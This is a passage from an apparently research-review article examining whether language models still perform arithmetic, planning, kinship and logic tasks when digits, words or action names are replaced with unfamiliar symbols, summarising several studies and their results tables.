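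A model can classify the altered text correctly by relying on the words that weren't replaced, so accuracy alone doesn't measure learning. Gemma 2 still correctly classified 80.8% of Amazon reviews as positive or negative when 60% of the vocabulary was subject to random replacement. Fang and colleagues therefore subtracted this accuracy from the accuracy with one-to-one substitution of the same words. The table shows the difference in percentage points when models were given 20 examples.

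| Task and share of vocabulary replaced | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 | OLMo | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews (50%) | +4.8 | +4.5 | +5.0 | +3.7 |
| Judging Amazon reviews (60%) | +7.6 | +5.3 | +3.0 | +4.2 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (30%) | +2.2 | +9.5 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (10%) | +1.8 | +1.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The average gap is about 3.3 points. With 50 examples, the gap for Llama on Amazon reviews rose to 10.1 points. A version of Llama with almost nine times as many weights was more accurate on both kinds of text, but its gap was no larger. Some of the small gaps are weak evidence about learning because the model could barely do the task. For example, OLMo chose the right continuation out of four about 26% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

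A positive gap shows that consistency helps, but the model may not have deciphered anything. If "apple" replaces "love" throughout, the model can learn that reviews containing "apple" tend to be positive without connecting the word to "love". The gaps were smallest for pronouns, where this shortcut is much less useful, but those tests also replaced the fewest words.

The evidence from inside the models has a similar problem. After seeing several one-to-one substitutions, Llama ranked the replacement word above the original as a likely next word, but it showed no such trend with random substitution. However, one-to-one substitution makes the same replacement word appear repeatedly, so a tendency to repeat recent words could produce this result.

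Fang and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to completely separate learning from recalling what a model already knows. De Wynter (2026) argues in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* that picking up a task from examples counts as learning in the mathematical sense, even though the model relies on its earlier knowledge to do it.

Pretrained models can recover much of a text's original wording when a substitution leaves the grammar visible. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most content words with nonsense but kept the word order, grammatical endings and many short function words. Given an altered version of a sports story published that day, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly turned "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" into "88 receptions for 884 yards", although it got the team names wrong. The numbers and the sentence pattern were clues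 that the story was about American football. The paper presents examples like this one but doesn't report success rates.

Scrambling every letter removes most of these clues. When Bafna and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 text in a disguised language with no other help, its translations were unrelated to the original. The models they tested couldn't undo the letter substitution even with step-by-step instructions. When GPT-5.1 also had a dictionary, example translations and notes on grammar, only 11.9% of its translations into English scored above the lowest possible mark.

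The lexinvariant network succeeded on a similar cipher, but it had trained on changing symbols from the start and read one character at a time. GPT-5.1 reads text in larger pieces, and substituting letters splits the text into unfamiliar ones. Bafna and colleagues also wanted a cipher that models couldn't break, so their check doesn't show how well GPT-5.1 or a newer model could do at best.

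## Arithmetic in pretrained language models when the digits are replaced

Pretrained language models have seen far more sums in digits than in any invented notation. In 2025, several models that were almost perfect at sums in digits got most sums wrong when letters replaced the digits. The models may not have learned a rule for addition, or they may have learned it but misread the letters. The published results only partly separate these explanations.

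### How models add ordinary digits

Language models that have to answer immediately, without writing out any steps, seem to combine many simple patterns rather than add column by column and carry, a method that works for numbers of any length. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four models completing short calculations such as 226 − 68. About 1.5% of the neurons in each of the later layers were enough to produce the right answers, and most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One became active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and slightly raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to the size of an input, to a remainder or to a pattern of digits. Many of these neurons each add a little to the score of 158, which ends up with the highest total, though no single neuron finds the answer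 alone.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". The network that learned addition on a 113-hour clock also added up several partial scores, but its cosines must all peak at the correct answer for every sum, while a collection of heuristics has no such guarantee.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, found similarly uneven accuracy in multiplication. They trained two models to multiply numbers of three to five digits. The models got the first and last digits of the answer right more than 95% of the time, but accuracy on the middle digits fell as low as about 10%. The last digit is easy because it depends on only two input digits. For example, 27 × 38 must end in 6 because 7 × 8 = 56. A middle digit depends on many input digits and on carries. Deng and colleagues conclude that the models learn shortcuts that map a few input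 symbols to one output symbol, not the multiplication algorithm. The shortcut for the last digit is still a correct rule, however.

Shortcuts like these may not extend to longer numbers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) describes a small Llama model trained on addition, whose internal activity clearly encoded the last digit of each input but hardly encoded the last digit of the sum. Accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits when the encoding of the sum's last digit was improved.

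The heuristics do work with different ways of asking. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that Llama 3 models used a core set of the same neurons for equations, word problems and Python code. When a model got a sum right in one format and wrong in another, copying these neurons' activity from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the mistakes in addition and subtraction. (The copied activity may already have contained the answer, so this doesn't fully explain the original mistakes.)

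All three formats used ordinary digits, though. A string such as "dcce" is unlikely to activate a neuron that responds to numbers between 150 and 180, so a model given letters has to either convert them into digits first or follow some other procedure.

### Addition in ten letters

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, built 100,000 addition problems with numbers of up to 20 digits. They rewrote some of the problems using ten one-to-one mappings from digits to other symbols. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models they tested, all from 2024 or 2025.

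| Model | Digits | Replacement symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.81 | 7.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.16 | 55.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.92 | 16.14 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.07 | 5.97 |
| GPT-4o | 93.39 | 9.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.00 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.63 | 4.01 |

Claude scored 7.5% or less with the new symbols, which is the accuracy given in the paper's abstract, but several other models did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, got more than half of the sums right.

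These scores are surprisingly low given how much help the prompt provides. It introduces ten letters, u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c, and lists the sums of all 55 pairs, such as d + d = a and e + e = da. It then explains how to add column by column and carry, and works through two examples. One is dcce + dae = adaa, where the rightmost column is e + e = da, so the model should write a and carry d.

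The prompt doesn't give the digit for each letter, but a reader can work it out. Adding u changes nothing, so u is 0. Every two-letter answer in the list begins with d, so d is 1. Since d + d = a, a is 2, and since a + d = i, i is 3. The remaining letters follow in the same way. In digits, the example is 1996 + 126 = 2122.

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models add by pattern matching and have not learned the rule. But their comparison changed the prompt as well as the symbols. The prompt for digits only told the model to think step by step, while the prompt for letters contained a page of rules, which can lower scores by themselves. When the researchers added the column method and worked examples to the digit prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's score for carrying fell from 74% to between 38% and 55%, depending on the version. With letters it was 0.13%, so the added rules cannot explain most of the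 drop.

### What misread letters would cost

Suppose a model adds digits perfectly and treats the letters as a code. To add two ten-digit numbers, it has to convert 20 letters into digits, add, and convert up to 11 digits back into letters. If each conversion is correct with probability 0.95, and mistakes are independent, the chance that all 31 are correct is 0.95³¹, or about 20%. If the probability is 0.90, the chance falls to about 4%. The table gives the final accuracy, in per cent, for a model that always adds correctly.

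| Reliability of each conversion | 5-digit numbers | 10-digit numbers | 20-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 85 | 73 | 54 |
| 98% | 72 | 53 | 29 |
| 95% | 44 | 20 | 4 |
| 90% | 19 | 4 | 0.2 |

If all the test sums had ten digits, Claude's score of 7.51% would correspond to about 92% reliability and Gemini's 55.99% to about 98%. These figures are rough because the real test mixed sums of different lengths, but they show that a model could grasp addition perfectly and still score low with letters.

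The result depends on how the model does the task. It could skip the conversion and use the list of letter sums directly, which would take ten look-ups for the ten columns and one more for most carries, or about 15 in all. If each look-up were 95% reliable, the model would get 46% of the sums right. Mistakes may also not be independent. If a model worked out a key once and then applied it perfectly, only the key's ten entries could be wrong, and if each had a 95% chance of being right, the whole key would be right 60% of the time.

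Small independent mistakes do seem to accumulate this way when models add ordinary digits. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Many mistakes came from columns that add up to 9 or 10, where a model can easily carry when it shouldn't or fail to carry when it should. If a model makes this mistake independently with probability *p* in each of *n* such columns, it gets all of them right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This formula fits some models well, although several were more reliable in the last such column than it predicts.

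### Slips or a missing rule?

If a model misreads letters at a steady rate, its accuracy should fall by about the same proportion with each extra digit. Yan and colleagues report Qwen2.5-7B's scores by length in two tables, but the scores differ between them. The predictions below assume 91% reliability, which best fits the higher scores.

| Digits in each number | Higher set of scores | Lower set of scores | Predicted |
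|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 55.43 | 29.11 | 52 |
| 4–6 | 24.33 | 0.07 | 22 |
| 7–9 | 9.37 | 0 | 9 |
| 10–12 | 3.73 | 0 | 4 |
| 13–16 | 1.87 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 18–20 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.4 |

The higher scores closely fit a steady rate of mistakes. They are hard to explain if the model only recalls familiar sums, because it had presumably never seen these strings of letters. But mistakes in adding the columns would produce the same curve as mistakes in reading the letters, so the fit doesn't show where the mistakes occur.

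The lower scores fall much too fast to fit a steady rate. They nearly match the results for a prompt to give a running total at each step (29.30% and 0.07% for the two shortest groups), so the two tables may describe different prompts. The model's overall score of 0.58% is closer to the lower scores.

In one version, the replacements are themselves digits, so that 0 might become 1. This takes as many conversions as using letters, yet accuracy on the shortest numbers was 1.3%, compared with 55.43% for letters. This is the clearest evidence that the digits' usual meanings interfered with the model's arithmetic, but a person told to read every 0 as 1 would probably also make more mistakes than with letters.

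Yan and colleagues also scored the column additions and carries separately, which could in principle show whether a model's errors came from the arithmetic or from misreading the symbols. Another language model, Phi-4, graded the written solutions. When letters replaced the digits, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 55.99% of the final answers right but scored only 19.80% for column addition and 24.56% for carrying. It is unlikely to have reached so many correct answers through wrong steps, so these scores probably depend on something besides correctness, such as how fully the model wrote out its work. A further score, "Map Acc.", may measure how well the fine-tuned models matched letters to digits, but the paper doesn't define it.

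Two of the paper's other tests concern ordinary digits and reveal little about the letters. In one, some smaller models got A + B right but B + A wrong in about 20% of pairs. Random errors would have the same effect, since a model that makes independent mistakes on 17% of sums, Qwen2.5-7B's error rate, would get exactly one of the two orders right in 28% of pairs. With ten answers sampled for each question, Qwen2.5-7B showed a completely consistent difference between the two orders in 151 of 50,000 pairs.

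In the other test, accuracy sometimes rose again as numbers got longer, which Yan and colleagues take as a sign that the models learned separate patterns for different lengths. Tokenisation can also cause uneven results. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, because its tokeniser splits numbers into groups of three digits, with any shorter group at the end.

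### The same models with a key

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did far better with meaningless symbols in an experiment De Leeuw and colleagues published in December 2025 than in Yan and colleagues' test, where they scored 9.59% and 16.14%. When De Leeuw and colleagues replaced the digits with random strings of letters, GPT-4o got 94% of the sums right and DeepSeek-V3 got all of them right.

De Leeuw and colleagues made the task easier by giving the models a key, putting spaces between the symbols, using numbers of three to five digits and accepting answers in ordinary digits. Their five sums need only about eight conversions each on average, so GPT-4o's 94% implies that it got more than 99% of conversions right. At that rate, it should get almost 80% of ten-digit sums right even if it also had to convert the answers back into symbols. Neither unfamiliar symbols alone nor conversion errors at this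 rate can therefore explain its collapse in the harder test. Something else about that test must have made mistakes much more common.

One possible explanation is the lack of spaces between letters, which lets a tokeniser join several letters into one token. *SubTokenTest* (2026) found that reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps, overcome this problem by spelling words letter by letter, but do worse when they are allowed to write less.

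The missing key may also matter. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) tested numerals from other writing systems, a natural version of the same substitution, and found much lower accuracy than with the usual digits. Worked examples with numbers restored much of the lost accuracy, while explicit hints made no noticeable difference. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from misreading the numerals rather than adding them incorrectly. However, Yan and colleagues' prompt also contained worked examples, so examples are not always enough.

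### When the new symbols form a sentence

De Leeuw and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the meanings of the replacement symbols would distract the models. They used the same five sums at five levels, each with more misleading replacements than the last. The table gives the percentage of correct answers out of 50 attempts at each level.

| Replacement symbols | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
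|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings of letters | 94 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Unrelated words | 90 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Words forming a statement | 82 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| Words forming a request for a longer text | 60 | 100 | 94 | 60 |
| Words forming a question with a one-word answer | 40 | 94 | 88 | 40 |

Only the two reasoning models, R1 and OpenAI's o1, answered the sentence instead of the sum, and this happened in 10 of the 1,000 responses. OpenAI's o1 did so in 3 of its 50 attempts at the one-word questions. R1 did so in 5 of its attempts at those questions and in 2 of the requests for longer text. Models much more often attempted the sum and got it wrong.

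The sums stayed the same, so the fall in GPT-4o's score from 94% to 40% is good evidence that familiar meanings interfere with the calculation. The size of the effect is less certain because GPT-4o and R1 have identical scores at four of the five levels, which is odd for such different models and may be an error in the paper's table. The most misleading sentences also contain instructions such as "answer in one word", which a model might reasonably follow.

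De Leeuw and colleagues suggest that writing out reasoning can make the distraction worse, because the model repeats the misleading words. That might explain R1's results, but o1 also writes out its reasoning and made only three mistakes in 250 attempts. That result is hard to reconcile with their broader conclusion that language models have no genuine capacity for reasoning.

### Training a model on the letters

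Fine-tuning continues a pretrained model's training on new examples, which may adapt it to the new symbols. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on sums written in either digits or letters. One method trained the model to reproduce correct solutions, and the other, called DPO, trained it to prefer correct responses to incorrect ones.

| Training | Accuracy with digits | Accuracy with letters |
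|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 83.00 | 0.58 |
| Correct solutions in digits | 97.17 | 0.00 |
| DPO in digits | 95.32 | 0.37 |
| Correct solutions in letters | 0.00 | 30.66 |
| DPO in letters | 50.73 | 24.10 |

Training with digits did not improve the model's arithmetic with letters. After DPO in digits, the model did slightly worse with letters than before, although Yan and colleagues write that DPO transfers better between notations. When the model trained on letters, DPO preserved more of its skill with digits than training on correct solutions did. The score of zero for digits after training on correct solutions in letters is ambiguous, because a model that had got into the habit of answering in letters would score zero however well it could add.

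Training on letters worked well for short numbers. The model trained on correct solutions got 97% of sums right with numbers of one to three digits, 69% with four to six, 23% with seven to nine, and none beyond 12. Accuracy fell faster and faster as the numbers got longer, rather than declining steadily as it would with a fixed error rate.

An earlier experiment gives better evidence that what models learn in pretraining is tied to digits. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on addition in base 9, where 8 is the largest digit and 1 + 8 = 10. They withheld a block of sums in which both numbers were close to 50 and trained the model on the rest. A model that had learned the rule should solve the withheld sums, while one that relied on similar sums should fail in the middle of the block, where it has no close examples.

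With ordinary digits, the fine-tuned model had no obvious gap in the withheld block. When the letters A to I replaced the digits 0 to 8, so that 1 + 8 = 10 became B + I = BA, the model still got nearly all its training sums right but failed in the middle of the block. A Llama 2 network trained from scratch on base-9 sums in ordinary digits had a similar gap. It got 30.2% of the withheld block right, compared with 92% when the withheld sums were chosen at random.

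Pretraining evidently helped the model fill in the block, but only when the sums used digits. Misreading the letters probably does not explain the difference, because the model had practised with them until it was nearly perfect. Tokenisation may still have contributed.

Hu and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 on just 100 sums of up to five digits, with solutions that quoted each line of an addition program before carrying it out. The model then got more than 95% of 12-digit sums right. In the mistakes they examined, models trained this way had always chosen the right rule but carried it out incorrectly. For example, a model might remove two digits from the end of a list when the instruction was to remove one.

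### Reasoning models and newer systems

Training on reasoning seems to help with unfamiliar symbols. Yan and colleagues tested a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. It got 27.19% of the sums in letters right, compared with 4.01% for the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, although it was slightly worse with digits. A smaller Llama model improved from 0.57% to 10.97%. The scores don't show whether these models learned a more general method of addition or just convert letters more carefully when they write out each step.

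Neither Yan and colleagues nor De Leeuw and colleagues tested any model newer than 2025, so their figures are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. Many newer systems can also run programs. In Bie and colleagues' tests with ordinary digits, Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more accurate when it could run code, and its remaining mistakes came from not using the code or from miscopying the result. If a model leaves the addition to a program, a test with replaced digits would measure little more than how reliably the model converts the symbols.

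## Logic, planning and kinship problems with the words replaced

When letters replace the digits in a sum, a model can turn them back into digits and add as usual. Planning problems can be harder to translate back. If a researcher replaces "pick up" with "attack" and gives no key, the model has to work out what it can do from the rules for "attack" alone.

### Stacking blocks under other names

Blocksworld is a standard test problem in AI planning, in which a hand moves one block at a time between a table and stacks of blocks. In one task, block C sits on block A, and B is on the table by itself. The goal is a single stack with C at the bottom, A in the middle and B on top. The plan takes six steps, shown here in the usual words and in one renamed version.

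| Usual words | Renamed |
|---|---|
| Unstack C from A | Feast C from A |
| Put down C | Succumb C |
| Pick up A | Attack A |
| Stack A on C | Overcome A from C |
| Pick up B | Attack B |
| Stack B on A | Overcome B from A |

The facts get new names too. A block with nothing on top of it has "province", a block on the table has "planet", and "harmony" means that the hand is empty. You can attack an object only if it has province and planet and there is harmony. Attacking it removes all three facts and gives the object "pain", the new word for being held. The words for hands and stacks are gone from the rules, but a plan that works in one version works in the other.

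The renamed version, Mystery Blocksworld, comes from PlanBench, a 2023 benchmark on which early language models scored close to zero. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) tested several later models on 300 four-block puzzles. When the words changed, accuracy fell from 40% to 2% for Llama 3.3 70B, from 92% to 18% for GPT-4.1, and from 96% to 35% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model.

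The prompts differ in more than vocabulary, though. The ordinary prompt explains the rules in everyday sentences, while the renamed one lists the facts that each action requires and changes. The renamed prompt still calls the objects "Block A" and "Block B", which is a clue to the original problem.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, avoided the first of these problems by writing every version in PDDL, a formal language for planning tasks, and changing only the names. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld tasks five times, with a growing share of the action and fact names replaced by meaningless ones. It solved 27 tasks with the usual names, 25 with a quarter of them replaced, 19 with half, 15 with three quarters and 16 with all of them. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its actions were malformed or broke the rules.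 Some of these errors may be copying mistakes, because an action with a misspelt name counted as a failure.

### Newer models on 360 planning tasks

The early failures are now mostly of historical interest. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) generated 45 new tasks in each of eight planning domains, such as delivering packages, running a lift and pushing boxes through a warehouse. PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks, but some of the new ones have hundreds. The researchers then replaced every action, fact and object name with a random string. A program checked each plan, and the models could not use other software.

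| Solver | Tasks solved, usual names | Tasks solved, random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −5.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu is a conventional planning program that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. It searches through possible sequences of actions without using the meanings of the names, so renaming doesn't affect it. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many of the renamed tasks as Scorpion Maidu.

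Every model that solved any tasks solved fewer after renaming, so familiar words still help. But the size of the effect for Gemini 3.1 Pro is uncertain, because each model attempted each task only once. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more package-delivery tasks with random strings than with the usual names, presumably by luck.

It also wrote much more reasoning when the names were random, and sometimes reached the limit of 65,536 tokens, so some of its failures may be unfinished attempts.

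### Recognising a disguised task

Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised the domain. For example, it recognised Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, from the way objects moved on a grid. Corrêa and colleagues found that it consistently recognised four of the eight domains and never the other four.

| Domain | Recognised? | Usual names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Yes | 34 | 31 |
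| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | Yes | 25 | 18 |
| Sokoban | Yes | 15 | 14 |
| Transport | Yes | 30 | 34 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | No | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | No | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | No | 16 | 15 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | No | 45 | 44 |

Gemini lost seven tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others, so recognition can't explain most of its success with random strings. The comparison would be misleading if Gemini needed recognition more in some domains than in others. The comparison also relies on the written reasoning, and a model might use what it knows about a domain without naming it.

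Recognizing a familiar problem takes some skill, because the model has to match the relations among meaningless strings to those of a problem it knows. But it can then translate the strings into familiar words and use any strategies it learned for that problem, so the test measures less of its ability to plan from unfamiliar rules.

QwQ-32B's results show how much recognition can matter. Kharlapenko and colleagues measured how many puzzles it solved in the PlanBench version of Mystery Blocksworld and in each of 19 more versions with different names. The table lists the replacements for "pick up", "put down", "stack" and "unstack" in nine of these versions.

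| Replacement words | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65 |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48 |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33 |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29 |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 27 |
| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14 |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7 |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5 |
| open, close, connect, disconnect | 5 |

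With the random strings, the model's output identified the task as Blocksworld, and the model needed only about 2,000 tokens of reasoning. Successful solutions to the other versions usually took 15,000 to 20,000. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that the model's training data contained a version of the puzzle with random strings. The invented words in the fourth row are just as meaningless, yet the model solved less than half as many puzzles with them. A test with random strings can therefore be easier than one with invented words if the model was trained on that version of the puzzle.

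Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that replacement words hurt the model's performance most when they belong together in another setting, such as a garden or a courtroom. The cooking words don't fit that conclusion well, since the model did about as well with them as with the invented ones. Words that nearly reverse the original meanings probably cause trouble too, as in the seventh row, where "release" means to pick up a block and "grasp" means to put it down.

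### What happens to a renamed word inside the model

A word's embedding is the same wherever the word occurs, but the activity it produces in later layers depends on the text before it. Kharlapenko and colleagues used this to track how QwQ-32B's representations of words like "attack" changed as it reasoned. At various points in the reasoning, they averaged the model's activity over the mentions of each action, then subtracted the average for all the actions in that version of the puzzle. The resulting vector for "attack" represented how it differed from "succumb", "overcome" and "feast".

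They compared these lists between versions. In one version "attack" means to pick up a block, and in another "illuminate" does. Early in the reasoning, the lists for the two words had little in common. The lists became more alike until about 7,000 tokens, around the point where the model usually stopped examining single actions and began combining them into plans. In the deeper layers, words for the same action ended up close together regardless of their ordinary meanings.

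The ordinary language model that QwQ was made from showed nearly the same change when it read QwQ's reasoning. The ability to adapt a word to its context therefore doesn't come from training on reasoning, but models trained to reason write texts long enough for the adaptation to happen.

Similar activity doesn't show that the model uses that activity to plan, because words that appear in similar sentences might produce similar activity for other reasons. So the researchers took the lists from late in successful solutions and mixed them into the model's activity early in its work on other puzzles. The most useful lists were averages over many versions, which should contain little about any particular word. They raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 percentage points when inserted at layer 40. Lists taken from the same version of the puzzle raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

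The best gains on single versions were much larger than the average, including 11 points for the "attack" version. But these figures exaggerate the effect because they come from choosing the best of four layers for each version after seeing the scores. The average gain is more reliable, and with about 100 puzzles per version, it amounts to solving one or two more puzzles.

In another experiment, Kharlapenko and colleagues entirely replaced QwQ's activity for the renamed actions with averages from all versions. The model did better when each action got its own average than when the averages were shuffled, so that "attack" might get the average for stacking. This is direct evidence that the model can use a representation of an action that isn't tied to its name. However, it kept reasonable accuracy even when every action got the same average, so it must also get much of the information it needs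 elsewhere, perhaps by drawing on the rules again. In a smaller set of runs, mixing in shuffled averages at the later layers helped about as much as mixing in the right ones. There is good evidence that QwQ forms name-independent representations, but only weak evidence that they account for much of its success.

### Family relations in made-up words

Planning tasks can require hundreds of steps, so a model may fail for many reasons besides the replaced names. In *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, Pashby (2026) used much shorter problems about family relations and defined each made-up word in plain English.

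In one problem, Ben is Eric's parent, Julia and Ben are siblings, and Julia is female. The model has to say how Julia is related to Eric. Another version of the problem defines nuk(x, y) as "x is a parent of y" and wug(x, y) as "x and y are siblings". It then gives the facts as nuk(Ben, Eric) and wug(Julia, Ben), and asks the same question in English. The answer to both versions is "aunt".

Pashby generated 500 such pairs and gave them to four models, three of which ran on a single consumer graphics card. The models first had to answer without writing any reasoning, and then could write up to a nominal 512 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

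| Model | English, no reasoning | Made-up words, no reasoning | English, 512 tokens | Made-up words, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6 | 29.0 | 83.6 | 84.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8 | 70.2 | 99.8 | 98.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2 | 86.2 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4 | 93.0 | 96.8 | 95.4 |

Without reasoning, every model did better in English, by 5.4 to 35.6 points. The largest gap, Qwen3.8-27B's, arose partly because the model often gave words that the test didn't accept, such as "grandchild" where the answer had to specify a grandson or granddaughter, and it did this more often with the made-up words. Qwen3.8-Max's small gap came mostly from problems about great-aunts and great-uncles. On the other 434 problems, it got 428 right in English and 422 with the made-up words.

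The two versions also differ in length, notation and sometimes the order of the facts. A third version with facts such as parent(Ben, Eric) would have shown how much of the gap came from the unfamiliar words and how much from the notation.

### Room to reason

With 512 tokens, the gap almost disappeared, mainly because the models improved on the made-up words. Qwen3.8-27B gained 45 points on these and 11 points in English compared with its original run without a reasoning channel.

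When the models could write only 32 tokens of reasoning, all four did worse on the made-up words than in their original runs, which had no reasoning channel. Pashby suggests that the limit may have cut them off before they finished working, so the result doesn't show that a little reasoning is harmful.

The same problem can distort other substitution tests, because models tend to write more when the words are unfamiliar. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes a robot-planning system using Qwen3-32B that had more difficulty with Blocksworld when the words were replaced with misleading English words than with gibberish. The misleading words led the model to write longer reasoning, and the system needed a larger budget to get past a 70% success rate. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri, 2026), a limit of 256 tokens per answer lowered accuracy on unfamiliar logic problems by 30 to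 54 points by cutting answers short. If both versions of a test have the same tight limit, some of the difference in their scores may come from the limit.

### A failure to combine or a failure to translate

Pashby considers two explanations for the kinship gap. A model's skill with family relations may depend on the familiar words. Or the model may have a general procedure for combining relations that works equally well in any vocabulary, but may sometimes fail to convert "nuk" and "wug" into a form the procedure can use.

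The overall scores fit either explanation. Gemma 4 31B got 98.2% right in English and 86.2% with the made-up words. A model that translated 88% of the problems correctly, and then solved them as well as it does in English, would get the same scores. Pashby argues that the model's skill would still depend on presentation even then, because translating is part of the problem it was given. This fairly describes the whole system, but the difference between the two explanations still matters for judging whether the model has learned a general rule.

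The results for separate relations help a little in explaining the gap. Gemma 4 26B's gap was only 2.9 points for grandchildren, which a model can find from two parent facts, so it seems to have had little trouble with the word for "parent". The gap was 19.6 points for aunts, uncles, nieces, nephews and cousins, and 51.5 points for great-aunts and great-uncles, even though finding a great-aunt takes only one more parent fact than finding an aunt. If the model misread each made-up word at a steady rate, one more easy word should not have widened the gap so much. Combining the facts, or finding the right English word for the result, must also have become harder.

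In a follow-up experiment, Pashby made the problems harder by adding unrelated family members. Gemma 4 31B then got 92.0% right in English and 56.4% with the made-up words. When the prompt listed the 15 possible English answers, these scores rose to 95.6% and 91.6%. Guessing at random from the list whenever it didn't know the answer would have added only about three points to the lower score. The list doesn't explain "nuk" or "wug", so the model had probably understood many of the facts and then failed at the last step, naming the relation. The list might also have helped by prompting the model to think in English terms from the start. Unlike Gemma, Qwen3.8-27B did almost ten points better on the made-up words than in English when given the list.

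These results support the view that Gemma, at least, uses a general procedure with unreliable steps before and after it. They don't show that the procedure works on the made-up words directly, because a model that can write out its reasoning can translate them into a sentence like "Ben is Eric's parent" and continue in English. Pashby tried telling the models not to translate, but they translated anyway.

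### Old rules under new names, and new rules

A made-up word in a logic problem can name either a familiar rule or one the model has rarely encountered. Rao and colleagues tested these cases separately. They used XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, under both its own name and the made-up name ZENT. Other made-up names stood for less common rules, such as BLIF, which is true only when the first input is true and the second is false. Each problem included the full truth table for its rule, and the model had to apply the rule several times in a row.

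None of the five models did significantly worse on ZENT than on XOR when they had to apply a rule five times. Llama 3.1 70B evidently had trouble with the less common rules rather than the strange names. With eight applications, it got 94.5% right on standard rules such as AND and OR, 96% on ZENT and 66.5% on the less common rules.

Names did affect how GPT-4o worked. It answered AND and OR problems with a single token, but wrote more than 300 tokens for each rule with a made-up name, including ZENT. With five applications, it was almost perfect on all of them. With two, it answered every XOR problem in one token and got 62% right, compared with 82% on ZENT. The familiar name may have led it to skip working it needed.

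A name can also affect the answer after the reasoning is complete. In one set of problems with seven applications, Claude Sonnet 4 got all 50 XOR problems right but only 41 of the 50 ZENT ones. In all nine mistakes, it correctly worked out that the result was true, then answered false. Marking only the final answers would suggest that it couldn't apply the rule under the new name, but its written steps show that it did.

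In *INDUCTION*, Batzoglou (2026) ran a small test of newer models. Each problem describes several miniature worlds of objects with properties and relations, and marks some of the objects. The model must write a logical formula that picks out the marked objects. Batzoglou renamed the properties and relations in 30 problems, so that P became Foo and R became Blorp. Gemini 3 solved 12 problems before the change and 10 after it, and GPT-5.2 went from 20 to 22. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The result suggests that exchanging one set of arbitrary names for another does models little harm. It does not show how losing familiar words would affect them, because the original names were already single letters with no useful meaning.

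None of these logic, planning and kinship experiments included the strongest models of late 2026. The gaps for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max are already small, so detecting any effect in stronger models may require harder problems.

### Language puzzles in altered spelling

Puzzles from linguistics competitions are one possible test. Each gives some phrases in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver has to work out enough of the grammar to translate others. A model that already knows the language can translate them without doing this. GPT-4o, for example, could translate an English sentence into Welsh even after researchers removed the information needed to solve the puzzle.

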